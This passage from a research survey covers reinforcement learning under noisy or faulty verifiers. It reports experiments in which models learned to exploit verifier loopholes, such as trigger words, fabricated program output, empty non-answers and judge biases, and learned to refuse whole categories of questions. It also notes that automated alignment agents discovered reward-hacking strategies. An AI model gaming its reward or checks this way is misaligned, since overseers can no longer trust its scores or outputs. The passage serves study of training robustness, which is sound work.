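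Hou also used the faulty verifier to pick the best of 32 answers from the untrained model. Selection achieved only 57% of the possible gain when 10% of the verdicts were flipped, and 14% when 30% were flipped. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, whereas a single mistaken verdict may cause a wrong answer to be selected. A verifier's performance at selecting answers is therefore a poor measure of how well it works for training.

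Plesner and colleagues tested whole-group flips at rates up to 50% with the Qwen model. The average performance loss stayed within one point at rates up to 20% and reached about two points at 30%, but with so few runs, the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points. Performance fell sharply at flip rates of 40% and above.

At 50%, the flipped test results carried no information on average, but the best score in each run still averaged 0.60, well above the untrained model's 0.487. The program also subtracted 0.25 from any answer without a properly marked code block and never flipped this penalty, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the format. An experimenter who wants a *J* of zero has to corrupt every part of the reward.

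Plesner and colleagues also varied false positives and false negatives separately, but their design could not compare the effects of the two. In each group, the program rejected either all of the right answers or none of them, and accepted either all of the wrong answers or none of them. If only one of these errors occurs, every reward in the group is equal and the model learns nothing from that group. So swapping the two error rates leaves the advantages unchanged, apart from a small effect of the format penalty.

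Errors in real verifiers seem to fall between the two kinds of flip. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, scored 24,998 groups of eight maths answers from a small Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. On average, eight such errors carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may arise because some questions are harder than others. A simulation that flips each answer independently leaves out this correlation, which can change the result considerably.

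### Correcting the reward when the error rates are known

If the experimenter knows *a* and *b*, a simple formula removes the errors on average:

corrected reward = (observed reward − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*)

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, an observed 1 becomes 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and an observed 0 becomes −0.2 ÷ 0.5 = −0.4. On average, a right answer then earns 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, which are the true rewards.

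Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed a "backward" correction of this kind for verifiers that make mistakes, such as rejecting 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3. They also proposed a "forward" correction that needs only the false negative rate, the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. Both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and the forward version learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. They estimated the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rule-based verifier had rejected.

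In ordinary GRPO, the backward correction has no effect. If the observed rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the corrected ones are 1.6, −0.4, −0.4 and 1.6. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as without the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either drop the division by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without errors.

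They tested the version without the division on GSM8K, training for a fixed time with a KL penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| *a*, *b* | *J* | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 74.33 | – | 65.69 | – |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
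| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

The uncorrected losses reach 30.7 points, much larger than those in Plesner's experiments. One likely reason is the KL penalty. Another is that the main runs omitted clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the model. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the uncorrected score by about six points.

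The correction cannot identify which rewards were wrong. Without the division by the standard deviation, it multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*, or 2 when *J* is 0.5. This increases the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, much as halving the penalty would. The corrected Llama runs beat the full-supervision run in two of the rows above, which may mean that the original penalty was too strong even for correct rewards. A fair test would include an uncorrected run with a weaker penalty.

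Some of the differences may also be due to chance. In another experiment, El Mansouri and colleagues applied the formula to rewards from a real reward model and kept the usual division, which should leave the advantages, and therefore training, unchanged. Accuracy nevertheless dropped from 76.47% to 72.82%. They took this as evidence that the formula needs their adjusted standard deviation, which gave 79.12%. But the 3.65-point drop more likely reflects variation between runs, and it is larger than the 2.65-point improvement they claim.

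Correction becomes unreliable as *J* approaches zero. When *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.5, an observed 1 becomes 6 and an observed 0 becomes −4, so each wrong reward has a large effect. Small mistakes in the estimated rates also matter more. If both estimates are too low by 0.05, the estimated *J* is 0.2 instead of 0.1 and the correction is half as strong as it should be. If both are too high by slightly more than 0.05, the estimated *J* is negative and training reverses.

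A single pair of error rates may also be inaccurate for most questions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated their rates before training, using reference solutions, half of which they had altered to be wrong. Those alterations may not resemble the model's own mistakes, and the rates can change as the model improves.

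### Carelessness and bias

Under random errors, a model's average training reward is *a* + *Js*, where *s* is the share of right answers. When *J* is positive, the model can raise this reward only by raising *s*. All wrong answers receive the same reward on average, so maximising the training reward also maximises the true reward, and the design rules out reward hacking before training starts.

A good result therefore shows that training works despite careless grading errors, which can help a developer decide whether to pay for a second check of every label or accept occasional slips and buy more labels. It does not show that training works despite a bias the agent can find. Suppose a grader accepts any wrong answer containing a certain phrase, and 20% of wrong answers contain it at first. The false positive rate starts at 0.2, as with a careless grader, but it can rise to 1 if the agent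 learns to use the phrase every time. With a false negative rate of 0.3, *J* would then fall from 0.5 to −0.3.

An experimenter also has to draw new random errors each time the model answers a question. A wrong entry in the answer key has a different effect, because the verifier then rejects every right answer to that question and always rewards the same wrong one. When Rahman and colleagues corrupted labels this way, a Llama model's training reward rose almost as well with mostly wrong labels as with correct ones, which suggests that the model was memorising the wrong answers.

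## Making the reward wrong in a consistent way

In May 2026, Egashira and colleagues published the clearest controlled test of systematic errors so far. They generated arithmetic questions and used a verifier with one deliberate fault at a time.

### Four outcomes on one arithmetic task

Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B were trained for 500 steps. Some reward faults rejected correct answers because of how the model had formatted its formulas. Others accepted wrong numbers close to the correct one, or any answer containing a chosen word. For comparison, some runs had random errors instead.

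The true reward followed one of four patterns. In an **ideal** run, the verifier makes almost no errors and accuracy rises normally. A **delayed** run reaches about the same accuracy, but later. In a **plateau**, accuracy improves but stalls well below the ideal level. In a **collapse**, accuracy eventually falls, sometimes to almost zero. The table shows percentage accuracy on 500 new questions.

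| Fault in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 | – |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delayed |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delayed |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delayed |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
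| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

Rewarding every answer that contained "python" cut the Qwen model's final accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, far below its starting accuracy. Random errors did much less harm, even when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers. It is unclear whether OLMo's run, which reached 80.0%, was only "delayed", because it ended 13.5 points below the ideal run and nobody trained it longer to see whether it would catch up.

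The untrained Qwen model scores 53.3% when it samples its answers less randomly, so some of the gain that led to the 64.3% plateau may come from answering more consistently rather than from better arithmetic.

The main results held up across three seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern.

### Conditional advantage

The two words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering, which the verifier rewarded along with the word. With "Certainly", a model opened with the word and then worked through the sum properly. With "python", it wrote something resembling a Python program and then made up the output. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637, it answered about −33.05.

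Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, meaning the feature that makes the verifier accept an answer:

conditional advantage = average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger

The true advantage is computed from correct rewards. Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets it right, wrong, wrong and right, so the true advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. A trigger that appears only in the two right answers has a conditional advantage of +1. A trigger that appears in one right and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0, and a trigger that appears only in the two wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −1.

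The team calculated this figure for hundreds of three-word phrases, using 9,216 answers from an untrained model. They then did 51 training runs with OLMo, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing one particular phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of answers before training | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
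| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage tends to produce a plateau. The model learns to write "add 740.756 to the result" at every step, which is a valid way to do a sum. But once every answer contains the phrase, every answer receives a reward, so the advantages are all zero and learning stops.

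A phrase with a negative conditional advantage can do great damage or none, depending on how common it is at the start. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about half as common, and it faded as the model learned to answer correctly without it. If a phrase is equally likely on every question, one that appears in 12.8% of answers will appear in about 42% of groups of four answers, while one that appears in 5.9% will appear in about 22%. The more common phrase therefore gets many more chances to earn a reward before the model has learned to do the sums.

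These two numbers sort the outcomes into rough types but do not give a formula for the damage. Gupta and Joshi describe the loss as following the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency, but the table does not support this. The product for "reason step by" is half that for "to the result", yet "reason step by" did far more harm. They also found a less consistent trend for single words than for phrases.

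Both numbers have to come from the model that will be trained. A small Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that fault had no effect on it. Rewarding nearly correct numbers only stalled the other models, but it made this one collapse at every tolerance tested except the strictest. The model could already produce near misses, so the reward gave it little incentive to improve.

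### Which flaws a model finds

Language models acting as judges have flaws, and a model in training will exploit only the ones it comes across. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaws a model would exploit. For each of 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer, they multiplied how often the untrained model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's error rate alone correctly predicted the first kind exploited in only six of those runs.

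Exploitation occurred only on hard questions, where an accepted non-answer is often the only rewarded answer in its group and so gets a large advantage. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model to produce these non-answers occasionally. Without this fine-tuning, they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps, so the result is about which flaw the model exploits first once it can exploit several.

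Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge instead. They added a bonus to its ordinary score when an answer contained certain words, expressed good wishes, followed a certain layout or praised itself. They tested each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

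In the other two settings, the model never exploited it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rewarded features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover them in time, so the model might have exploited it in a longer run.

The model began exploiting a bias sooner when answers with the rewarded feature also tended to be good, although this trend rests on only six runs. On health questions, it began exploiting the self-praise bonus at step 460, compared with step 91 for the wording bonus and step 68 for the good-wishes bonus. A 300-step pilot run would therefore have missed the self-praise bias, which was the most harmful of the three. Training with that bonus lowered the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. The other two biases left the score slightly above where it started.

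### When a smaller error does more harm

Suppose the right answer is 100 and a verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110. Raising the lower limit to 100 removes half of the wrong answers it would accept. But when Egashira and colleagues halved their tolerance in this way, both models did worse, especially OLMo.

A likely reason is that the narrower, one-sided range changes which number is safest to aim for. Suppose a model's answers land within 5 of the number it aims for. With the wide range, aiming at 100 always earns the reward. With the one-sided range, aiming at 100 earns it only about half the time, because answers just below 100 fail, while aiming at 105 always earns it. Training therefore pushes the model to overestimate. The wide range doesn't reward greater precision, but it also doesn't push the model's answers away from the true value.

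The one-sided verifier had the lower error rate at the start of training, so choosing between the two verifiers by that rate would have meant picking the worse one.

### Rejecting right answers

The verifier with the highest initial error rate did comparatively little lasting damage. It rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything and *J* was close to zero. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repetitive filler. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual.

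Combining this fault with the "Certainly" fault had opposite effects on the two models. Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from writing "Certainly", and was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely. These results could not have been predicted by testing each fault separately.

A model can avoid rejections that depend on how it writes by writing differently, but it can't avoid rejections that depend on the question it is asked. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Saying "I don't know" earned half the reward of an accepted answer. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that a Llama model already answered correctly. A strict language-model judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 other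 capitals of former states that it had known before.

The model retained the knowledge, since it got 94% of the refused capitals right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". To confirm the cause, they took a more lenient set of verdicts and changed only the 12 about former states. Accepting all 12 led the model to refuse 5% of the unseen capitals, while rejecting all 12 led it to refuse 90%.

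Yue and Vance found that overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem, because the judge mainly changed which questions the model refused. False negatives can therefore do more than delay learning. When the model has a safe alternative to answering, it can learn to stop answering a whole category of questions, and only a breakdown by question type will show this.

### Adding occasional true rewards

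An obvious remedy for a biased verifier is to use a reliable one occasionally. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with the correct one at regular intervals. When they did this on one training step in ten, runs that had previously plateaued were only delayed. In the collapsing case, the same frequency slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. Preventing it required the correct verifier on one step in two.

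The models usually kept the trigger even when their accuracy recovered. They learned to include it and answer correctly, which satisfied both verifiers. From then on, the faulty verifier accepted everything, so the advantages on its steps were zero and the model learned nothing from them. Nearly all further learning came from the true-reward steps. If one step in ten uses the true reward, a 500-step run has only 50 of these.

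In the collapsing case, the faulty steps train the model to stop doing arithmetic. Once almost no answers are right, most groups get four zeros on a true-reward step, and the model learns nothing from them. Occasional true rewards probably have to take effect before the collapse, because afterwards there are few correct answers left to reinforce.

This experiment bears only indirectly on the 2016 hope that a sparse but reliable reward would keep an agent from corrupting easily obtained signals. In that proposal, the agent uses such a signal only as evidence about the true reward, whereas here the signal was itself the reward on up to nine steps in ten. Training rewarded the models for triggering the signal and gave them no use for it as evidence, and they triggered it every time, which made it uninformative. The result counts against simply mixing reliable and unreliable rewards. A test of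 the original idea would remove the reward from the faulty steps and let the agent use the verifier's verdicts only to predict the true reward.

The mixture also needs the equivalent of a labelled-data-only run, which here means training on the 50 true-reward steps alone.

Making the fault intermittent also helped. When answers containing "python" received an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not end in complete collapse. At 50%, neither model exploited the word and training was almost normal. This is slightly surprising, because an answer containing the word still received at least 0.5 on average, while an ordinary answer at first received about 0.2. Presumably the models learned to do the sums before they could learn to exploit the word.

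### Tests that let wrong programs through

Planted faults are convenient to study, but they may be easier to exploit than those in real verifiers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied natural errors in tests for short Python problems. Zhang registered the main analyses before collecting the data. One set of runs rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for passing the original tests, about three per problem. The other runs used a newer set of about 105 tests per problem. Both sets of runs used the same 250 training problems and five seeds.

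During training, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the stricter tests. But on new problems, the models trained with the stricter tests were only 0.20 points better, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75, well below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The leak inflated the training score but had little measurable effect on what the models learned.

The wrong programs that passed mostly contained the kinds of mistakes that the untrained model already made. Their share of the rewards did not grow over 400 steps, or over 800 steps in a follow-up with two other small models. One reason may be that each weak test has its own gap, so a model cannot learn a single trigger that works on every problem. Also, when a right and a wrong program both pass, they get the same advantage, so training does not favour the wrong one.

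The result is weaker evidence of safety than the 0.20 suggests. Training improved the models by only about two to three points on new problems of the same kind, and by less on a second set, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the gain. Larger models might also find exploits that these could not. The number of errors is also uncertain, because when Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the stricter tests, only about 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the stricter tests.

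Plesner and colleagues also used these original tests as the "true" reward in their experiments, so even their "error-free" runs contained some false positives.

Natural false negatives seem to matter more on larger software tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,001 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real codebase. The tests often check for details of the original developer's fix that aren't in the report. In 55% of the tasks, at least one test rejected a reasonable alternative fix.

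Removing or repairing these tasks improved a 9-billion-parameter model by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, a common shortcut, did not produce a similar gain, although 74% of them had a faulty test. Every attempt at those tasks scored zero, so the model learned nothing from them. The harm more likely came from tasks the model sometimes solved, where the reward favoured fixes that happened to match the unstated details.

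The same team added tests that caught about a quarter of the false positives. Training reward on the affected tasks fell by 13 points, but performance on new tasks did not change detectably. That agrees with the leaky-test result, although about three quarters of the false positives remained.

### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

Errors in an answer key are also persistent, and they can do more damage than leaky tests. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined an earlier finding that a Qwen maths model learned nearly as well from wrong labels as from correct ones. The supposedly wrong labels were answers the model itself had produced. Zhu and Kang checked them and found that 16.4% were correct, for example because a problem had several valid answers and the original key listed only one.

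With the right answers removed, a model trained only on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and about the same as one rewarded for any answer in the requested format. Averaged over five benchmarks, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. A model trained on random numbers as labels did even worse, scoring lower than it had before training.

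The average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because the model was already inclined to give the wrong answers. Training then made it more confident in them. When allowed several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

Human mistakes had similar effects. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 62% of them. Five models trained on the uncorrected examples scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. A method designed to correct for noisy rewards did not reliably help, and in the maths experiments it failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Such methods assume that errors are random, but these errors were tied to particular questions.

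### "Good enough" and "destructive"

The titles of the papers by Plesner and colleagues and by Zhu and Kang seem to contradict each other. Gupta and Joshi point out that the two groups studied different errors, with one studying random flips and the other studying wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. Calculating *J* separately for each affected question helps explain why this difference matters.

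If the reward is flipped at random 20% of the time, *J* is 0.6 on every question. A leaky test accepts the right programs and some wrong ones, so *J* is usually positive and at worst zero. If a question's label is wrong, *J* is negative on that question as long as the model sometimes gives the labelled answer, so training pushes the model away from the correct answer each time the question comes up.

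The reported losses are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. Plesner's models lost less than a point on average with 20% of groups flipped, and Zhu and Kang's lost 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels. The tasks and scoring differ, so these figures only show that neither "good enough" nor "destructive" fairly describes modest error rates in general.

Plesner and colleagues say that their random flips do not represent persistent blind spots. They also tried replacing the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score during training was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for the real tests. These were single runs, and the two verifiers differed in more than their error rates, but the smaller one was clearly not good enough to replace the tests.

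The model in the "python" case collapsed because the reward favoured a way of answering that was nearly always wrong. *J* does not explain this collapse. The verifier never rejected a right answer, so *J* could fall no lower than zero, and random errors with the same *J* would at worst have stopped the model from learning. Similarly, in one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model trained against an unmodified language-model judge ended up giving only the same empty opening phrase for 94% of its answers.

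A false positive rate that climbs during training is a warning sign that the model is exploiting a fault in the verifier. The rate climbed when the arithmetic verifier accepted near misses. When the verifier instead accepted wrong answers of a certain length, which was hard for the models to target, the rate mostly stayed below 30% and the fault only delayed training. Measuring the rate requires a trusted check, but a random sample of the model's wrong answers is enough.

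## Replacing the supervisor with a weaker one or with the model itself

If AI systems become much more capable than people, people will have to judge work they don't fully understand. Researchers can imitate this situation today by having a small model supervise a larger one on a task with known answers. In the extreme case, a model supervises itself, so the supervisor knows nothing that the student doesn't.

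### A small model teaching a larger one

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a large model from the GPT-4 family to predict labels produced by a smaller model from the same family, without using reinforcement learning. If the large model had learned to predict the labels perfectly, it would have copied every mistake in them. The team hoped that it already understood the task from pretraining, so that the labels only had to indicate which task was wanted.

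The table shows the performance gap recovered, with the small model as the baseline.

| Task | Plain training | With the best additions |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% (up from about 25%) for the weakest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Higher, especially for larger students |
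| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | About 30–40% |

A different addition worked best on each task. On the language tasks, an extra training term made the student more confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. In chess, the small model taught a slightly larger one, which then taught the next. For preferences, the team first trained the student on the conversations without showing it which answers people preferred. The 30–40% figure also depends on using correct labels to choose when to stop training, which a real weak supervisor could not do.

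Burns and colleagues list the poor result on preferences, the task that RLHF depends on, as an open question. Overfitting to the supervisor's mistakes probably explains only a little of the poor result, since stopping training at the best moment recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap, compared with 15 on the language tasks. The extra training on conversations helped more, by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the students had no ready-made concept of a preferred answer for the weak labels to draw out.

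Leike, who worked on the study, took the result as some evidence that RLHF will not scale and will leave strong models performing well below their ability. He added that people differ from small models, so the result supports this by analogy but does not prove it.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The study describes two differences between its experiment and people supervising future models that could make its results look too good. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may find human mistakes easy to imitate. The students in the experiment had no practice predicting their supervisors' mistakes, and larger students copied those mistakes less often than smaller ones did.

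The GPT-4 models' training data also included text by people who could already do many of the tasks. Nobody will have written down superhuman knowledge, so it may be harder to draw out of a model. As a partial check, the team used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to supervise a newer model that had learned from unlabeled images. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet.

The team measured how accurate the weakly trained reward models were but never trained an agent against one, which is a more important gap for reinforcement learning. A judge in reinforcement learning has to score new answers as the student improves, unlike a fixed set of labels, whose mistakes don't change. The judge's accuracy can fall on these new answers even if the judge itself stays the same, as in the earlier example of a verifier without an answer key.

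### Later studies, including one by AI agents

Weak supervision can also fail when the student is given a different kind of data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that strong models then often did worse than their weak supervisors. Their method combines several weak models and learns during training how much weight to give each, and it gave more weight to the more accurate ones. It beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data, but it needs supervisors that make different mistakes.

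The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. Two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days on four existing methods, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student and a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, agents running Claude then raised the recovery to 97% in five more days, or 800 agent-hours, for about $18,000. In the project's research report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical.

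The 97% is good evidence that agents can raise a measurable score, but much weaker evidence that a weak teacher is now enough. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) notes that the agents also discovered reward hacking strategies. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production and that each of the nine agents had access to a server that evaluated its methods. Over 800 hours, this access allows a lot of selection using the hidden true reward, so the winning method may suit only the dataset used to select it. Burns's team also checked results against correct labels many times while developing its methods, but it held back its largest model and about half of the language tasks.

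### From easy questions to hard ones

People could also label only the questions they can judge reliably and hope that the model applies what it learns to harder ones. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalization and treat it as a semi-supervised problem in which only the easy questions have labels. As with active labelling, the labelled questions aren't representative of the rest.

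*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how well training on easier problems improves performance on harder ones. It trained models on 7,500 MATH competition problems with correct answers and tested them on AIME, a much harder competition. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 4.4% to 18.3% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 1.7% to 11.3% on the 2025 ones. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 6.9% to 10.6% on the 2024 problems but stayed below 1% on the 2025 ones. Without a comparison run trained on hard problems with correct answers, it is unclear whether 18.3% is close to what the Qwen model could have achieved.

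### Majority votes and the 92% figure

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) needs no labels. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without the answers. The model answered each question 64 times, the most common answer became the pseudo-label, and the model trained on 32 of its answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on the science benchmark fell by 1.4 points.

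Early in training on AIME, the pseudo-label chosen by vote was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the pseudo-label is wrong, any wrong answer that differs from it still correctly gets a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". This happened often because the untrained model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total.

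Suppose the correct answer is 9, and a model's 16 answers include two 7s, one 9 and 13 other wrong numbers, all different. The vote picks 7, so the two 7s wrongly get a reward of 1 and the 9 wrongly gets 0. The other 13 rewards, or 81%, are right. When the vote is right, all the rewards are right. The vote was right on 37% of questions, so if 92% of all rewards were right, about 87% were right on the questions with a wrong vote (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.87 ≈ 0.92).

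This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if about 13% of the model's answers were right at the start, a verifier that rejected everything would have been correct about 87% of the time and given the model no training signal. A wrong vote makes *J* negative, as a wrong entry in an answer key does. In the example, the two 7s each get an advantage of +2.65, and the 9 gets −0.38, the same as the other wrong answers.

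The useful signal probably comes mainly from the 37% of questions on which the vote was right. The model also votes again as it improves, which can make later votes more accurate. This may explain why a smaller model's average score on another maths test, AMC, ended more than 20 points above its majority-vote score before training.

### Why voting eventually collapses

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe mathematically how voting makes a popular answer more popular. If each round of training ran until it reached the best policy for that round's votes, then

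new odds of the majority answer = old odds × *e*<sup>1/β</sup>

where β is the strength of a KL penalty measured from the model at the start of the round. With β = 1, an answer given 40% of the time rises to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. Real updates go only part of the way. But if the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving it every time, whether or not it is right.

He et al. saw much the same when they trained a small Qwen model on each of 25 maths problems separately, using a reward for confidence. The model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training just made the model more confident in its initial answer.

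They then trained a model on about 17,000 questions, using majority voting as the reward. At first, the model did as well as or better than one trained on correct answers. Later, its accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. The team varied four training settings for five different self-generated rewards, and performance eventually declined in nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

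The formula doesn't fully explain this collapse. If every question kept its original majority answer, accuracy would settle at the starting model's voting score. Since TTRL rose above that score and a collapsing model falls below it, training on some questions must have changed the majority answer on others in both cases.

The amount of data also matters. With 32 or 128 questions, training stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. Training on 32 questions improved scores on other maths tests even when nearly all the majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that a small dataset changes the model only locally, so voting may be safe for adapting a model to a small set of test questions. TTRL's success on small benchmarks therefore doesn't show that voting can replace labels in a long training run.

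He and colleagues also propose that the step at which a model collapses can predict how much it would gain from correct rewards. The prediction worked well across seven models and took less than a fifth of the computation of full training. They define a collapse as reward accuracy below 1%, so calculating the measure requires the correct answers, although they present it as needing none.

### Confidence and consistency as rewards

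Voting needs answers that a program can compare. A self-certainty reward avoids this by scoring how strongly the model favours some next words over others:

self-certainty = average over the answer of KL(uniform distribution ‖ model's next-word distribution)

With a vocabulary of two words, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a score of 0, 90% and 10% give 0.51, and 99% and 1% give 1.61. The formula does not refer to the question, so a wrong answer receives the same score as an equally confident correct one.

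Related rewards fail in different ways. When He and colleagues rewarded the total probability of an answer, the model wrote very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated most slowly. But when Chen and colleagues rewarded self-certainty, performance improved at first and then collapsed, so the stability of this reward probably depends on the settings.

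Another approach rewards agreement between answers to different questions. AISI describes a 2025 method by Wen and others that looks for labels that predict one another well and are logically consistent. For example, a model shouldn't rank answer A above B, B above C, and C above A. The method nearly matched training on human supervision.

Consistency rules out some mistakes, but a false set of beliefs can also be consistent. Reversing all three preferences in a consistent ranking gives another consistent ranking, much like the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues. The method therefore works only if the model's pretraining favours the true set. AISI asks whether it could correct a model that starts out misaligned, since pretraining might then favour the wrong set. AISI also notes that the evidence comes from short problems with obvious related questions. On longer tasks, the model would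 have to work out which related questions to check its answer against.

### Adding one outside check

JURY-RL keeps the vote but checks the winning answer. The model answers each question eight times. Software then translates the question and the most common answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean, a program that checks proofs. If the proof succeeds, answers that match the most common one earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The table gives average scores on nine tests of maths, coding and general ability.

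| Reward | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Self-certainty | 29.75 | 28.39 | 40.95 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proved votes only, 0 for all other groups | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| JURY-RL | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Correct answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

On average, JURY-RL matched training on correct answers, but the checks alone achieved less. Learning only from voted answers that had been proved changed average scores by +0.8, −0.3 and +1.8 points compared with plain voting.

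The rest came from what JURY-RL does when a proof fails. It sets aside the most common answer and favours the more popular of the remaining ones. Suppose the eight answers are four 7s, three 9s and one 5, and the proof of 7 fails. With the published settings, the advantages are about −0.02 for each 7, +0.84 for each 9 and −2.42 for the 5. Training then favours 9 even though nobody has checked it, and most strongly discourages 5, which might be right.

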